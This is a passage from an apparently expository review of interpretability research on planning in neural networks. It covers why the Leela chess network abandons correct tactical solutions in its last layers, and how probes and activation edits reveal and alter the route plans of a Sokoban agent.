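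Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle *forgotten* when the correct first move is the top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the output. They searched the Lichess puzzles with filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to give more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the position arose. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 in the corresponding set of solved puzzles. They found the same kind of forgetting in the other Leela networks they examined, but ran the experiments described below only on T82.

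In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, but the network's final choice is a quiet move in 68.3% of them. All five further examples that Sandmann and colleagues discuss in detail involve a sacrifice. In one, the probability of a rook sacrifice that wins material falls from 88% after layer 10 to 12% in the output, behind two rook moves that sacrifice nothing and would keep the game about level.

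The network also estimates who will win. When it is run again on the positions after each move, it rates the solution above its own choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. This does not show that the network had already detected the win in the original position. There it gives the player an average winning chance of only 21.6%, compared with 63.0% in solved puzzles. After the solution is played, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6%.

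Sandmann and colleagues explain the low figure with a standard equation for the value of a position:

V(s) = Σ π(m | s) · V(s, m)

The value of a position should equal the average of the values after each possible move, weighted by the probability that the player chooses that move. In forgotten puzzles, the network gives the solution a probability of 16.9% on average, which contributes about 13 percentage points to the winning chance. Including all the other moves brings the weighted average to 23.0%, close to the network's direct estimate.

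The two outputs therefore agree, because the network rates the position about as highly as it should for a player who finds the solution one time in six. But if the network had worked out the whole winning line, we might expect that line to affect the estimate more. The 97.0% figure shows that the network rates the position highly one move later, and a program would have to try the move to use that rating.

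### Look-ahead in forgotten puzzles

Better evidence comes from repeating the three tests described earlier. Sandmann and colleagues patched one square at a time in 5,597 forgotten puzzles and found the same pattern as in solved ones, with large effects at the target square of the third move. They count look-ahead as present if patching that square lowers the log-odds of the correct move more than 95% of patches to random squares do. By this standard, look-ahead is present in 85.9% of the puzzles.

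They then cut the connection in L12H12 from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target. In more than 10% of forgotten puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. In 61.6%, it had a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 connections all at once. L12H17 and L13H3 showed a similar pattern, while L11H10 and L11H13 had no visible effect.

In the forgotten puzzles, probes identified the 3rd move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Some of this gap may come from the puzzles themselves, because probes on a network with random weights also did worse on the forgotten ones.

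These results show that information about the 3rd move is present and affects the output, but not that it produced the solution at the intermediate layer. In the queen puzzle, the correct move already ranked first after layer 0, long before L12H12 could affect the ranking. Four queen captures, three of them with check, then shared 98% of the probability. The readout may have favoured captures, one of which happened to be correct. Since nearly all solutions in this set start with a forcing move, a crude preference for such moves would often rank the correct move first.

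Sandmann and colleagues tested this in 2,068 puzzles where look-ahead was present and the solution ranked first after layer 13. They cut connections and checked whether the solution still ranked first at that layer.

| Connections cut | Share of puzzles in which the solution lost first place |
|---|---|
| The 3rd-to-1st-move connection in L12H12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in L12H12 | 9.8% |
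| The strongest other connection in L12H12 | 5.8% |
| The 3rd-to-1st-move connection in both L12H12 and L13H3 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

The controls matter because the solution's lead was often narrow, with a median probability of 39%, so even an irrelevant disturbance could dislodge it. The excess over the controls is large, and in a substantial minority of these puzzles the intermediate solution seems to depend on look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues treat the figures as lower bounds because the information can also travel by other routes. That is reasonable, but in the remaining puzzles the layer may still have had the right answer for a simpler reason.

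### A late shift towards caution

To explain why the network abandons these solutions, Sandmann and colleagues measured what kinds of moves each layer prefers. They used Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that evaluates a position by adding up handwritten terms. They class four of these terms as safety: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, the player's threats and the opponent's threats.

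For each term c and layer ℓ, they calculated

Δc(ℓ) = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(after m) − c(now)]

A layer's preference for a term is the average change in that term if the player picks moves with the probabilities read from that layer. Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that improves king safety by 0.2 pawns and 30% to one that worsens it by 0.1. The layer's preference for king safety is then 0.14 − 0.03 = 0.11 pawns.

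In ordinary positions, the early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11, the preference shifts towards protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The terms describe only the position immediately after a move, so they don't account for a checkmate two turns later.

This makes caution a plausible cause. The previous section described a similar case in the larger network BT4, where *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* linked a missed checkmate to features for the safety of White's king and queen. The high share of quiet moves in the output is weaker evidence for caution than it seems, because most legal moves are quiet. When a network switches from a capture or a check to another move, the new move will often be quiet even if caution plays no part.

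### Steering the network away from caution

Sandmann and colleagues therefore changed the preference directly. For each term, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the full network's preference for it. They averaged this direction over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, then added or subtracted it at every square while the network processed a puzzle.

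The best result came from steering at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6% to 92.4%. To avoid overstating the effect, the researchers chose the steering strength on a random half of the puzzles and measured the result on the other half, repeating this for 200 random splits. The best strength was usually half the average size of the activations. That is a large change, but 50 random directions tuned in the same way did much worse.

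They then applied this setting, unchanged, to the forgotten puzzles, excluding 53 that were also in the general set. The network now solved 71.7% of the remaining puzzles.

If caution suppresses solutions that the network has already found, steering should help mainly in forgotten puzzles. With steering, the network solved 62.4% of these in the general set, but it also solved 34.4% of the larger group of puzzles that no layer had solved. The published rates imply that about 280 of the 519 puzzles gained were forgotten ones and about 240 came from the larger group. The network also failed 129 puzzles that it had solved without steering.

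Nearly half of the gain therefore does not come from recovering an earlier top choice. Some of these solutions may have ranked just below the top throughout, so that less caution was enough to move them into first place. But puzzles are also designed to reward aggressive play, so a general push towards aggression would solve some of them without any look-ahead.

Sandmann and colleagues tested one version of this objection, that the steering directions merely represent captures, checks and similar moves. Terms that distinguish these moves more clearly tend to steer better, with a correlation of 0.45 for the recovery of forgotten puzzles. However, three of the four safety terms improve play by more than this relationship predicts. The fourth, the safety of the player's own king, exceeds the prediction only slightly and helps only in the last layers.

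The effect of early steering fits their explanation better. Steering at layer 2 towards attacking the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual values through the intermediate layers, and about three-quarters of the improvement came in the final layer. If an aggressive bias had helped the network find the solutions, their probability should have risen from the early layers on. At least in these puzzles, steering seems to weaken a late correction more than it helps the network find the move.

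Caution is probably useful in most games, though. Miłosz and colleagues trained a larger Leela network further in several ways. Training on puzzles alone improved its tactics the most but lowered its playing strength by about 260 rating points. When they trained the network by self-play and kept it close to its original move probabilities, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9% without any loss of strength. In 71% of the original network's failures, the solution had been its second choice, and the failures that the new training fixed were mostly of this kind. It fixed none in which the original network had given the solution a probability below about 5%.

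### What the training target asks for

The search that Leela learned to imitate almost always favors the correct move in the forgotten puzzles over the cautious one. Sandmann and colleagues ran this search with its original training settings on every forgotten puzzle. On average it gave 93.1% of its visits to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4% of the puzzles. If these positions had come up in training, the target would have favored the correct move, so training would not have rewarded the final layer for the cautious moves.

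These positions probably never came up in training, so the network had to generalize from others. A preference for caution in its later layers could have reduced its errors over the whole training set while increasing them on these positions. The comparison between the last two layers supports this explanation.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move on top after layer 13 | 43.7% | 76.7% |
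| Correct move on top in the final output | 0%, by definition | 100%, by definition |
| Layer 13 closer to the training target than the final output | 77.5% | 7.3% |

If the network played its layer 13 choice instead of its final one, it would solve about 3,800 of the forgotten puzzles but fail about 5,500 of those it now solves. The last layer therefore corrects more mistakes than it introduces, even in tactical puzzles. The forgotten puzzles are the cases where late revisions, though usually right, were wrong. The first row shows that in more than half of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move had already lost first place before the final layer.

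Search can correct most of these errors. The full Leela program finds the correct move in 53.7% of forgotten puzzles when limited to 8 positions, 92.0% with 128, and 99.1% with 2,048. It succeeds because the network evaluates the position as winning once the search has tried the move. When the search takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of the final layer, it finds 75.3% with 8 positions, so the final layer increases the amount of search needed to find these particular solutions.

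### Having an algorithm and acting on it

Sandmann and colleagues conclude that the network "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it". The network does compute the solution in some forgotten puzzles, but saying it does not use it is too strong. In the queen puzzle, cutting the connection in L12H12 reduced the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%, so the network was using the information, but other factors outweighed it.

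Cutting the connection lowered the log-odds of the queen capture by 1.79. In the published probabilities, the retreat to c8 led the capture by ln(37.0/5.8), or about 1.85. For the two moves to tie, the connection's contribution would have had to be roughly twice as large, with everything else unchanged. Patching and ablation can show that a mechanism contributes to a move's score, but whether the network plays the move also depends on all the other contributions.

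Researchers therefore cannot conclude from look-ahead in a position that the network will play the move it supports, or from a missed checkmate that look-ahead was absent. The second point affects how to interpret the evidence from composed problems in the previous section. Even when the network solves a puzzle, it may represent the right continuation but choose the right first move mainly for other reasons. Cutting the connection in L12H12 gives some direct evidence against this, but only for the puzzles in which the network then changes its move.

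Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified how the network implements its caution. If researchers could measure the effects of caution and look-ahead separately, they could compare the two and predict, before reading the final output, on which puzzles the network will find the right move but play another.

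## Reading and editing the plan of a Sokoban agent

Two groups have predictably changed the current move of the Sokoban agent, the DRC, by editing its representation of a future one. Researchers have not yet done this with Leela. Both Sokoban groups wanted to explain results that Guez and colleagues obtained in 2019 by watching the agent play.

### What the agent's behaviour suggested

Guez and colleagues trained the DRC and several other networks on Sokoban for a billion steps. Some of the others had a built-in planning procedure. In DRC(3,3), the first number is the number of layers and the second is the number of ticks before each action.

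| Network | Built-in planning structure | Test levels solved |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep convolutional network | None | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates 15 steps ahead with a model of the game | 84% |
| ATreeC | Builds a tree of possible futures | 57% |
| VIN | Repeatedly updates the value of each location | 56% |

The DRC outperformed the networks designed for planning, but two ordinary networks with no memory did too, which makes the DRC's ranking poor evidence that it plans.

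The DRC also generalized to more boxes than it had trained on. Its performance fell by 3.5% when the number of boxes rose from four to seven, compared with 18.5% for a DRC(1,1) and a reported 34% for I2A.

The most suggestive result came when Guez and colleagues held the agent still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave it extra ticks of computation on an unchanged board. It then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels, while a recurrent network without the DRC's grid layout did not improve. They had built the medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) failed ten times when its memory was erased at every step, so the set may favour levels where carrying unfinished computation forward helps.

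None of this shows whether the network improves a plan while it waits or only spreads information across the board. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, so they did not have to choose between these explanations.

### Two predictions for every square

Bush and colleagues guessed that an agent whose layers work square by square would also plan square by square. They trained probes to predict two things about each square:

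- whether the agent will step onto it again before the level ends and, if so, from which direction it will next do so;
- whether the agent will push a box off it again and, if so, in which direction the next box will go.

Each probe predicts one of four directions or "never". The correct labels come from the rest of the episode, so they describe what the agent does, even when a better solution exists.

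The smallest probes read only the 32 memory activations at one square in one layer. For box pushes, their F1 scores for the four directions ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 in layer 1, 0.91 to 0.93 in layer 2, and 0.81 to 0.88 in layer 3. Scores for the agent's own steps were lower, ranging from 0.72 to 0.84 across all layers.

A probe on one square of the raw board scored zero for three of the four box directions and 0.31 for the fourth. A single square is too weak a baseline. With a 3 × 3 patch of the raw board, the scores rose to about 0.40 to 0.42. A probe on the same patch of the network's activations scored 0.92 to 0.94, hardly better than a probe on a single square in layer 2. The network therefore seems to store information about each square's future at that square. The 3 × 3 baseline still covers only nearby walls and boxes, so it cannot show how much of the network's advantage comes from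 planning.

The predictions for all the squares together form a map of arrows. The arrows mostly make connected routes from boxes to targets, and early in the level they often already form a complete solution. Most errors concern how the agent will walk when it is not pushing a box. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent plans the boxes' routes first and then fits its own movements around them.

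### How the map changes while the agent waits

Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 ticks of computation. The F1 scores of both predictions rose during the wait. Neither the board nor the probes changed, so the improvement must come from the network's own processing. The scores measure how well the map matches what the agent does afterwards, so they would also rise if the agent settled on a bad plan and followed it.

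On handmade levels, the researchers watched individual routes develop. Some grew forward from a box, others backward from a target, and several could grow during the same tick. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, in which a program searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet.

The agent also changed routes that would not work. In one level, the map first showed a box going down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few ticks later, the map showed a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the planned routes for two boxes led to the same target until one of them switched to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route, the agent found a way around it in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the agent used it in three examples and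 kept the old route in two.

These are chosen examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often. Bush and colleagues ran a more systematic test using levels with a corridor that has one box and its target at the far end, and another box next to a target at the entrance. Pushing the nearer box straight onto its target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor.

The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of these levels when the corridor had length 2, two extra steps at length 10 and three at length 14. We would expect this if the agent searched along the corridor, but also if a simpler signal took time to travel the same distance. The maps help distinguish these explanations. In the examples with the longest corridors, the agent's planned path grew backward from the far box. When the path reached the entrance, the agent changed its next move and pushed the nearer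 box out of the way.

### Forcing the long way round

To test whether the agent uses the map, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the agent can reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it can push a box to a target by a short or a long path. Each set consists of 25 designs and their rotations and reflections. Without intervention, the agent takes the shorter path.

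The researchers edited the activations g at a square by adding the weights w_k with which the probe detects answer k:

g′ = g + w_k

At every step, they added the weights for "never" along the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or the box had taken that first step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with weights from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size.

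| Layer edited | Agent's route | Agent's route, random control | Box's route | Box's route, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeed surprisingly often, and their results vary widely between sets of random weights. With only two routes available, any disturbance that diverts the agent from the short one may send it down the other. The effect on box routes in layer 1 is therefore modest, but the other effects are large.

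The researchers edited only part of the long route. In the examples they show, the network filled in the rest, and the map displayed the whole detour after four steps. But when they left out the "never" edits, the success rate fell, especially for the agent's own path. The result depends more on blocking the short path than on inserting a new one.

Bush and colleagues also used edits to improve the agent's play. They made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without thinking time, though it solved the vast majority when given enough. They edited the agent's plan at the corridor entrance to indicate that it would later step inside. The edit did not specify where the nearer box should go. When made in layer 2, it was highly successful, leading the agent to push the box aside and solve levels it would otherwise have failed.

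This is stronger evidence than a detour, because damage to a network seldom makes it solve harder puzzles. The chess studies lack this kind of result, in which changing a represented future step changed the present action in a predictable way. It would show a form of look-ahead even if the network merely had a rule against pushing boxes onto squares it expects to walk through, because such a rule uses a representation of the future.

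Editing the direction of the nearer box did no better than random weights in layer 2, but in layer 3 it worked much better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3.

### The plan and the benefit of waiting appear together

If thinking time helps an agent by improving its plan, the agent should not benefit from it until it has learned to represent plans. Bush and colleagues tested 50 copies of their agent, saved every million steps early in training. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels it solved with five steps of thinking time than with none.

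Copies with better maps solved more additional levels after waiting, while those with poorly developed maps gained little reliable benefit. The copies whose maps improved most over the 15 ticks also tended to solve the most additional levels.

A correlation within one training run is weak evidence of cause, because many abilities improve at the same time. The corridor edits are more direct evidence, since inserting one step of the plan could replace the thinking time. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained their own agent eight times as long, found that most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million training steps. On hard levels, the benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps and then levelled off. On medium levels, it slowly shrank, perhaps because the agent had learned when to take extra time without being forced to.

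### Longer predictions and more precise edits

Taufeeque and colleagues tested similar probes on the hard levels, which Guez and colleagues had selected because a partly trained DRC(3,3) failed each of them ten times. The probes took all 192 activations at a square as input. Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming.

The probe for box directions had an F1 score of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the probe for the agent's own directions. It predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened, which is a long way ahead given that half of the ordinary training levels have solutions of 30 steps or fewer. The 90% figure covers only moves the agent made, whereas F1 also penalizes predicted moves that never happen.

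For their edits, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the smallest change to the activations h that would raise a probe's score for the chosen direction to a set level α. If p is the probe's list of weights for that direction, the edited activations are

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

where ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the score p·h is 12, α is 30 and ‖p‖² is 4. The formula adds 18/4 = 4.5 times p, which raises the score by 4.5 × 4 = 18, to exactly 30. If the score is already above 30, nothing changes. The method that Bush and colleagues used would add p once, which raises the score by 4 wherever it starts, in this case only to 16. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores of the other directions to zero, and report that they needed this more precise method to see effects on hard levels.

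They then checked whether the agent's behaviour changed to match the edit.

| What the edit changes | Average success | Success with the best of three alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target it will fill next | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Taufeeque and colleagues calculated the second figure because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck. They tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock. But three attempts will succeed more often than one even if deadlocks play no role. If each had an independent 49.3% chance, at least one would work 1 − 0.507³ = 87% of the time. For the agent's direction, the same calculation gives 20%, almost exactly the observed figure. The higher numbers are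 therefore not evidence that deadlocks explain the failures, and the averages better measure how strongly an edit controls the agent.

The average of 49.3% for box directions is still a large effect, since the edited move was often a bad one in a difficult level. Most of the time, the agent abandoned a poor route once the editing stopped. In a nearly empty level, it followed edited box directions for four steps, then found a shorter route from its new position. The network evidently keeps revising its plan, and the edited route was only one influence on it.

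### Why the two teams' figures differ

Bush and colleagues report success rates above 90% for changing the agent's direction, while Taufeeque and colleagues report 7.1%. In the first study, the agent's path was easier to change than a box's, but in the second it was much harder. The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect these figures.

| | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
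|---|---|---|
| Levels | Handmade, with one short and one long option | Positions from the hard set |
| Squares edited | The short route and the start of the long one | The current square of the agent or box |
| Duration | Repeated during the episode | A single step |
| What counts as success | The agent solves the level by the long route | The agent's action changes to match the edit |

The choice of levels probably matters a lot. In the handmade levels for the agent's path, all the boxes are in one region and both paths lead there, so the agent can change its path without changing its plan for any box. On a hard level, a box's route often determines where the agent must stand. To push a box left, for example, the agent must be on the box's right. An edit that changes one of the agent's steps leaves the box's route in place, and the network can use that route to restore the step.

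Taufeeque and colleagues have some direct evidence for this from a simple level with one box and two equally good paths. Without an edit, their agent went right for three steps, then turned back and went left. When they edited the agent's direction on the first step, it committed to the path the researchers chose. So the agent can follow such edits on an easy level, even though it resists them on hard ones. They conclude that box directions take priority and the agent's own directions are secondary guidance.

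Repetition should matter too, because a single edit at one square leaves the old plan on all the other squares, and later ticks can undo the edit. Bush and colleagues kept suppressing the whole short route. Neither team varied the levels, the number of squares and the duration separately, so we can't tell how much of the gap each explains.

### Pacing to gain time

Taufeeque and colleagues also gave the agent six extra steps of thinking time at the start of a level. It solved a further 6.9% of all levels this way, but failed 2.2% that it had solved without the extra steps. In those further levels, the agent without thinking time had placed its first box about four steps too early. Thinking time seems to help mainly by preventing a hasty push that cannot be undone.

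Even when it isn't forced to wait, the agent sometimes gains this time by walking in a loop back to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such loops on medium levels, most of which began in the first five steps.

The agent loses 0.1 points for every step and earns 10 for finishing a level. Pacing one step away and back therefore loses only 0.2 points. Ignoring the other rewards and any preference for earlier ones, this is worthwhile if it raises the chance of finishing by more than two percentage points.

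Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's represented plan was worse at the start of loops than at comparable times in other episodes, with F1 scores of 51% and 68%. The plan then improved faster during loops, by 0.96 points per step compared with 0.60 elsewhere. This fits the idea that the agent paces to finish its plan. However, a worse plan also has more room to improve, and the researchers matched the comparison steps by time, not by plan quality.

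Replacing the loops with waiting is a better test. Forcing the agent to think for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another experiment, the researchers stopped the agent just before it began a loop and made it wait for as many steps as the loop had taken. In at least 60% of the levels, it then took the same path as it had after the loop for at least 30 steps. The walking itself was evidently unnecessary in these cases. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a post about this work, describes the agent finding a solution during the thinking time and then carrying it out immediately.

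They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still. When standing still carried a smaller penalty than walking, the agents stood still more often, but the total time they spent looping or waiting stayed about the same. This suggests that training rewards the extra computing time, whether the agent gets it by looping or by waiting.

Taufeeque and colleagues may overstate the case when they call most of the pacing deliberate. A probe for whether the agent was in a loop had an F1 score of only 31%, compared with 13% for always answering yes, and they conclude that the network does not seem to represent being in a loop. Perhaps an unfinished plan gives no clear direction, so the agent moves back and forth until the plan is ready. The substitution experiments would give the same results whether or not the pacing is deliberate.

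### Larger levels

The DRC normally accepts only 10 × 10 boards, because its final layers require a fixed number of activations. The layers that hold the plan have no such limit. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with probes for the next action and combined the probes' outputs from all the squares. They did not retrain the rest of the network.

The modified agent solved 221 of the 486 levels that fitted within the original size, 38 of the 203 larger in one dimension, and 64 of the 484 larger in both. These levels came from collections made for human players, and some had many more boxes than the agent had seen in training. The largest levels it solved had three to four times the area of its training levels, and one required 128 thinking steps.

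These results show that the original final layers are not essential to the agent's ability. They are weaker evidence of planning, because local rules can also carry over to larger boards. Even so, a fixed set of quick reactions does not easily explain the level that needed 128 steps.

The agent solved simple levels that required pushing boxes along a zigzag corridor up to a size of 15 × 15, but it failed from 16 × 16 onward, however long it waited. In these larger levels, it pushed the boxes through some of the lanes but did not complete the route. A general search program given unlimited time would not have this size limit.

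### Smaller and non-recurrent networks

Much of this does not require three layers and three ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found a shorter-range plan in a one-layer, one-tick network, DRC(1,1), with an F1 score of 72.3% for box directions. The plan improved with thinking time. The agent also paced in loops, but forcing it to wait removed only about 60% of them.

Bush and colleagues tested two other ways to arrange nine layers of computation. A DRC(1,9), which runs one layer nine times, solved 84.9% of ordinary levels but gained only 0.8% on medium levels from five thinking steps. A DRC(9,1), which runs nine different layers once, solved 94.2% and gained 5.3%. Both had maps that improved with time, and edits could redirect both agents. In the DRC(9,1), only the later layers represented the plans clearly. Probes for box routes worked slightly better in layer 8 than in layer 6, but edits worked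 much better in layer 6.

A ResNet has no memory between actions and cannot benefit from waiting. Yet a probe on the ResNet that Taufeeque and colleagues trained reached an F1 score of 84.5% for box directions and predicted about 80% of moves 50 steps ahead. The network recomputes this plan from the board at every step, and the plan improves through the early and middle layers. Bush and colleagues studied a 24-block ResNet that seemed to settle the box routes by about the tenth block and its own movements by about the sixteenth. Editing its plan redirected this agent too. A network can therefore represent a plan without recurrence, though recurrence is useful for improving the plan over time.

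Newer work supports this trade-off between depth and time. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a two-layer recurrent agent began Sokoban levels with less complete plans than a four-layer one, but caught up over the next few steps, early enough to preserve its performance. *Looped Actor* (2026) describes a network that repeats its computation before acting and outperforms the DRC(3,3) on the same type of level. Its probes test for the optimal plan rather than the agent's own future behavior, so they would miss a poor plan that the network represents and follows.

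### Does the agent compare plans?

Bush and colleagues take changes in the planned route as evidence that their agent evaluates its plans. Taufeeque and colleagues also saw such changes. In one level, the probe first predicted that a box would go down and to the right, then later predicted a different route. But they found no sign that the agent held several complete plans at once and picked the one with the highest value.

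The researchers looked for such values using the agent's second output, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Probes that read the whole board explained at least 97.7% of the variation in this estimate. Probes on individual squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and the researchers, checking by eye, saw no sign that these gave different values to different routes. They think the whole-board probes mostly count the squares that the agent will step on, since each step reduces the reward.

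Taufeeque and colleagues also compared the agent with A*, a standard search program that examines promising positions first. The number of positions A* examined poorly predicted how much thinking time the agent needed. From these two results, they concluded with low confidence that the agent does not search.

The low confidence is appropriate. The agent could score routes by something other than expected reward, such as whether they reach a free target, and a probe for expected reward would miss that. The comparison with A* is also weak evidence. A* examines positions one after another, whereas the DRC updates every square at once and could extend many routes in parallel. Its thinking time might then depend more on the length of the routes than on their number. Levels that need more thinking steps do tend to have longer solutions.

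In a rare failure in one level, the agent pushes a box onto a target, removes it to make room for a second box, then keeps swapping the two indefinitely. An agent that compared the final results of its plans should detect that one target cannot hold both boxes. Yet in the examples from Bush and colleagues, their agent resolved the same kind of conflict before it moved. The network may settle competition between routes locally, in a way that usually works but never evaluates a whole solution. Probes cannot easily identify such a mechanism, so Taufeeque and colleagues later traced the weights that extend and suppress each route, as the next section describes.

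## How the Sokoban agent builds its plan

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the Sokoban agent's weights to explain how the network finds a route from a box to a target. A probe can reveal the agent's plan and an edit can change it, but neither explains how the network finds the route. The agent is the one Taufeeque and colleagues had trained for their probe study. In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues presented a revised version of the paper as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

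### Path channels

The researchers inspected all 96 of the network's output channels and found that many, which they call path channels, correspond to a direction. In a box-down channel, a high activation at a square means the agent will push a box down from that square. The network represents a route as a chain of activations across several path channels. For example, if a box will go two squares right and then one down, a box-right channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a box-down channel is active on the third.

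The real channels are less tidy, since some use negative activations where others use positive ones, and many patterns are offset by a square or two from the squares they represent. The researchers corrected for these offsets and labelled the channels by eye.

| Group | What its activations represent | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 |
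| Agent movement | The direction in which the agent will leave a square | 10 |
| Combined path | A mixture of two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action, local | The agent's next action, at the agent's own square | 4 |
| Next action, everywhere | The agent's next action, at every square | 4 |
| Entities | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | Unknown | 21 |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To check the labels, the researchers tried to predict each channel's activations from the current board and the agent's later moves. For the box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activations, compared with 0.21 without the later moves.

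The network has several channels for each direction, partly because they cover different periods. Short-term channels represent roughly the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent steps 10 to 50. This is useful when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The probes in the previous section could give only the next direction for each square, but the network can also store the later one in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

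The handover depends on how the network computes an activation. In the researchers' simplified version, the formula is

h = o · tanh(μ + i · j)

Here i, j and o are numbers that the network recomputes at every tick, and μ is a constant that replaces the older contents of its memory. j lies between 0 and 1 and controls how much of the signal gets through. Suppose one box will soon move right across a square and another will later move down from it. Until the first push, a short-term right channel keeps j close to zero in a short-term down channel, so that down channel stays inactive. After the push, j rises, and the signal from the long-term down channel gets through. The simplification is imperfect, since fixing the memory at its average at the start of each step lowered the network's performance by 21%.

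To test the labels, the researchers edited channels at 10,000 moments in ordinary levels. They counted a success if they could get the agent to take any alternative action.

| Channels edited | Success | Earlier probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent movement | 53.2% | 20.7% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% | – |
| Next action, local | 98.9% | – |
| Next action, everywhere | 99.7% | – |

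The probe figures are the higher ones from the previous section, which also allowed three attempts. The channels are clearly better than the probe for the agent's own movement, but for boxes the margins of error overlap, so the channels may be no better. The agent-movement score is still low, partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers also counted cases where it was. The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are not evidence of planning, because these channels feed almost directly into the choice of action.

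### From the boxes' routes to an action

Bush and colleagues suggested that the agent plans the boxes' routes first and fits its own movements around them, and the network's weights support this. Each kernel in the network's layers is a 3 × 3 grid of weights that sets how one channel's activations around a square affect another channel at that square. One kernel copies activations from a box-down channel into an agent-down channel, shifted up one square to where the agent must stand to push the box.

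The agent-movement channels then compute how the agent can reach the boxes. The local next-action channels extract the direction at the agent's current square. Four other channels copy that direction across the whole board, where the network's final layers read it.

### How a route grows

The network's first stage, an encoder that amounts to a set of 9 × 9 kernels, produces the first segments of a route almost directly from the image of the level. For a box-right channel, the encoder activates squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target. The route therefore starts at both ends, as Bush and colleagues had seen in their maps.

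Other kernels lengthen these segments. In a box-right channel, they activate the next square to the right of a segment that started at a box, and the next square to the left of one that started at a target. Some kernels make turns by activating a channel for a different direction. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a route usually turns only where it can't continue straight. Each kernel reaches just one square, but the network has nine layers of computation per step, so a route can grow by several squares before the agent acts.

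This description applies to the average of many kernels. When the researchers plotted individual kernels between box-down channels, many showed the expected pattern, but most did not.

The encoder and the channels that mark targets add negative values at the squares where a route should end. Without these values, the kernels would extend the route through walls and past its target.

Negative values also let the network abandon a route. The kernels that spread positive activations along a path spread negative ones too, so a bad value at one end can travel back and erase the squares before it. Taufeeque and colleagues illustrate this with a 20 × 20 level in which the segment growing backward from the target comes to a fork:

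1. The segment can continue straight or turn. Going straight wins because its weights are larger.
2. It reaches a wall, turns, and runs into a second wall.
3. A strong negative value appears at the second wall and travels back along the segment towards the fork.
4. The activation for going straight weakens at the fork, and the turn takes over.
5. The new segment meets the one growing from the box, which completes the route.

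The researchers then made the values at the second wall positive. The network no longer backed out, and its planned route went through the wall.

They repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. In each case, a square's activation had fallen by more than half in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The researchers attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in short-term channels, such as competition between directions. This is plausible, but they did not separate those cases, so the evidence for backtracking is stronger for distant plans than for immediate ones.

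### Competition between directions

The network may extend several routes for the same box, which would leave two or more directions active on one square. The short-term channels resolve this through a winner-takes-all mechanism, in which each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others on that square. The long-term channels are not part of this competition, so the network can store a later move without disturbing the current one.

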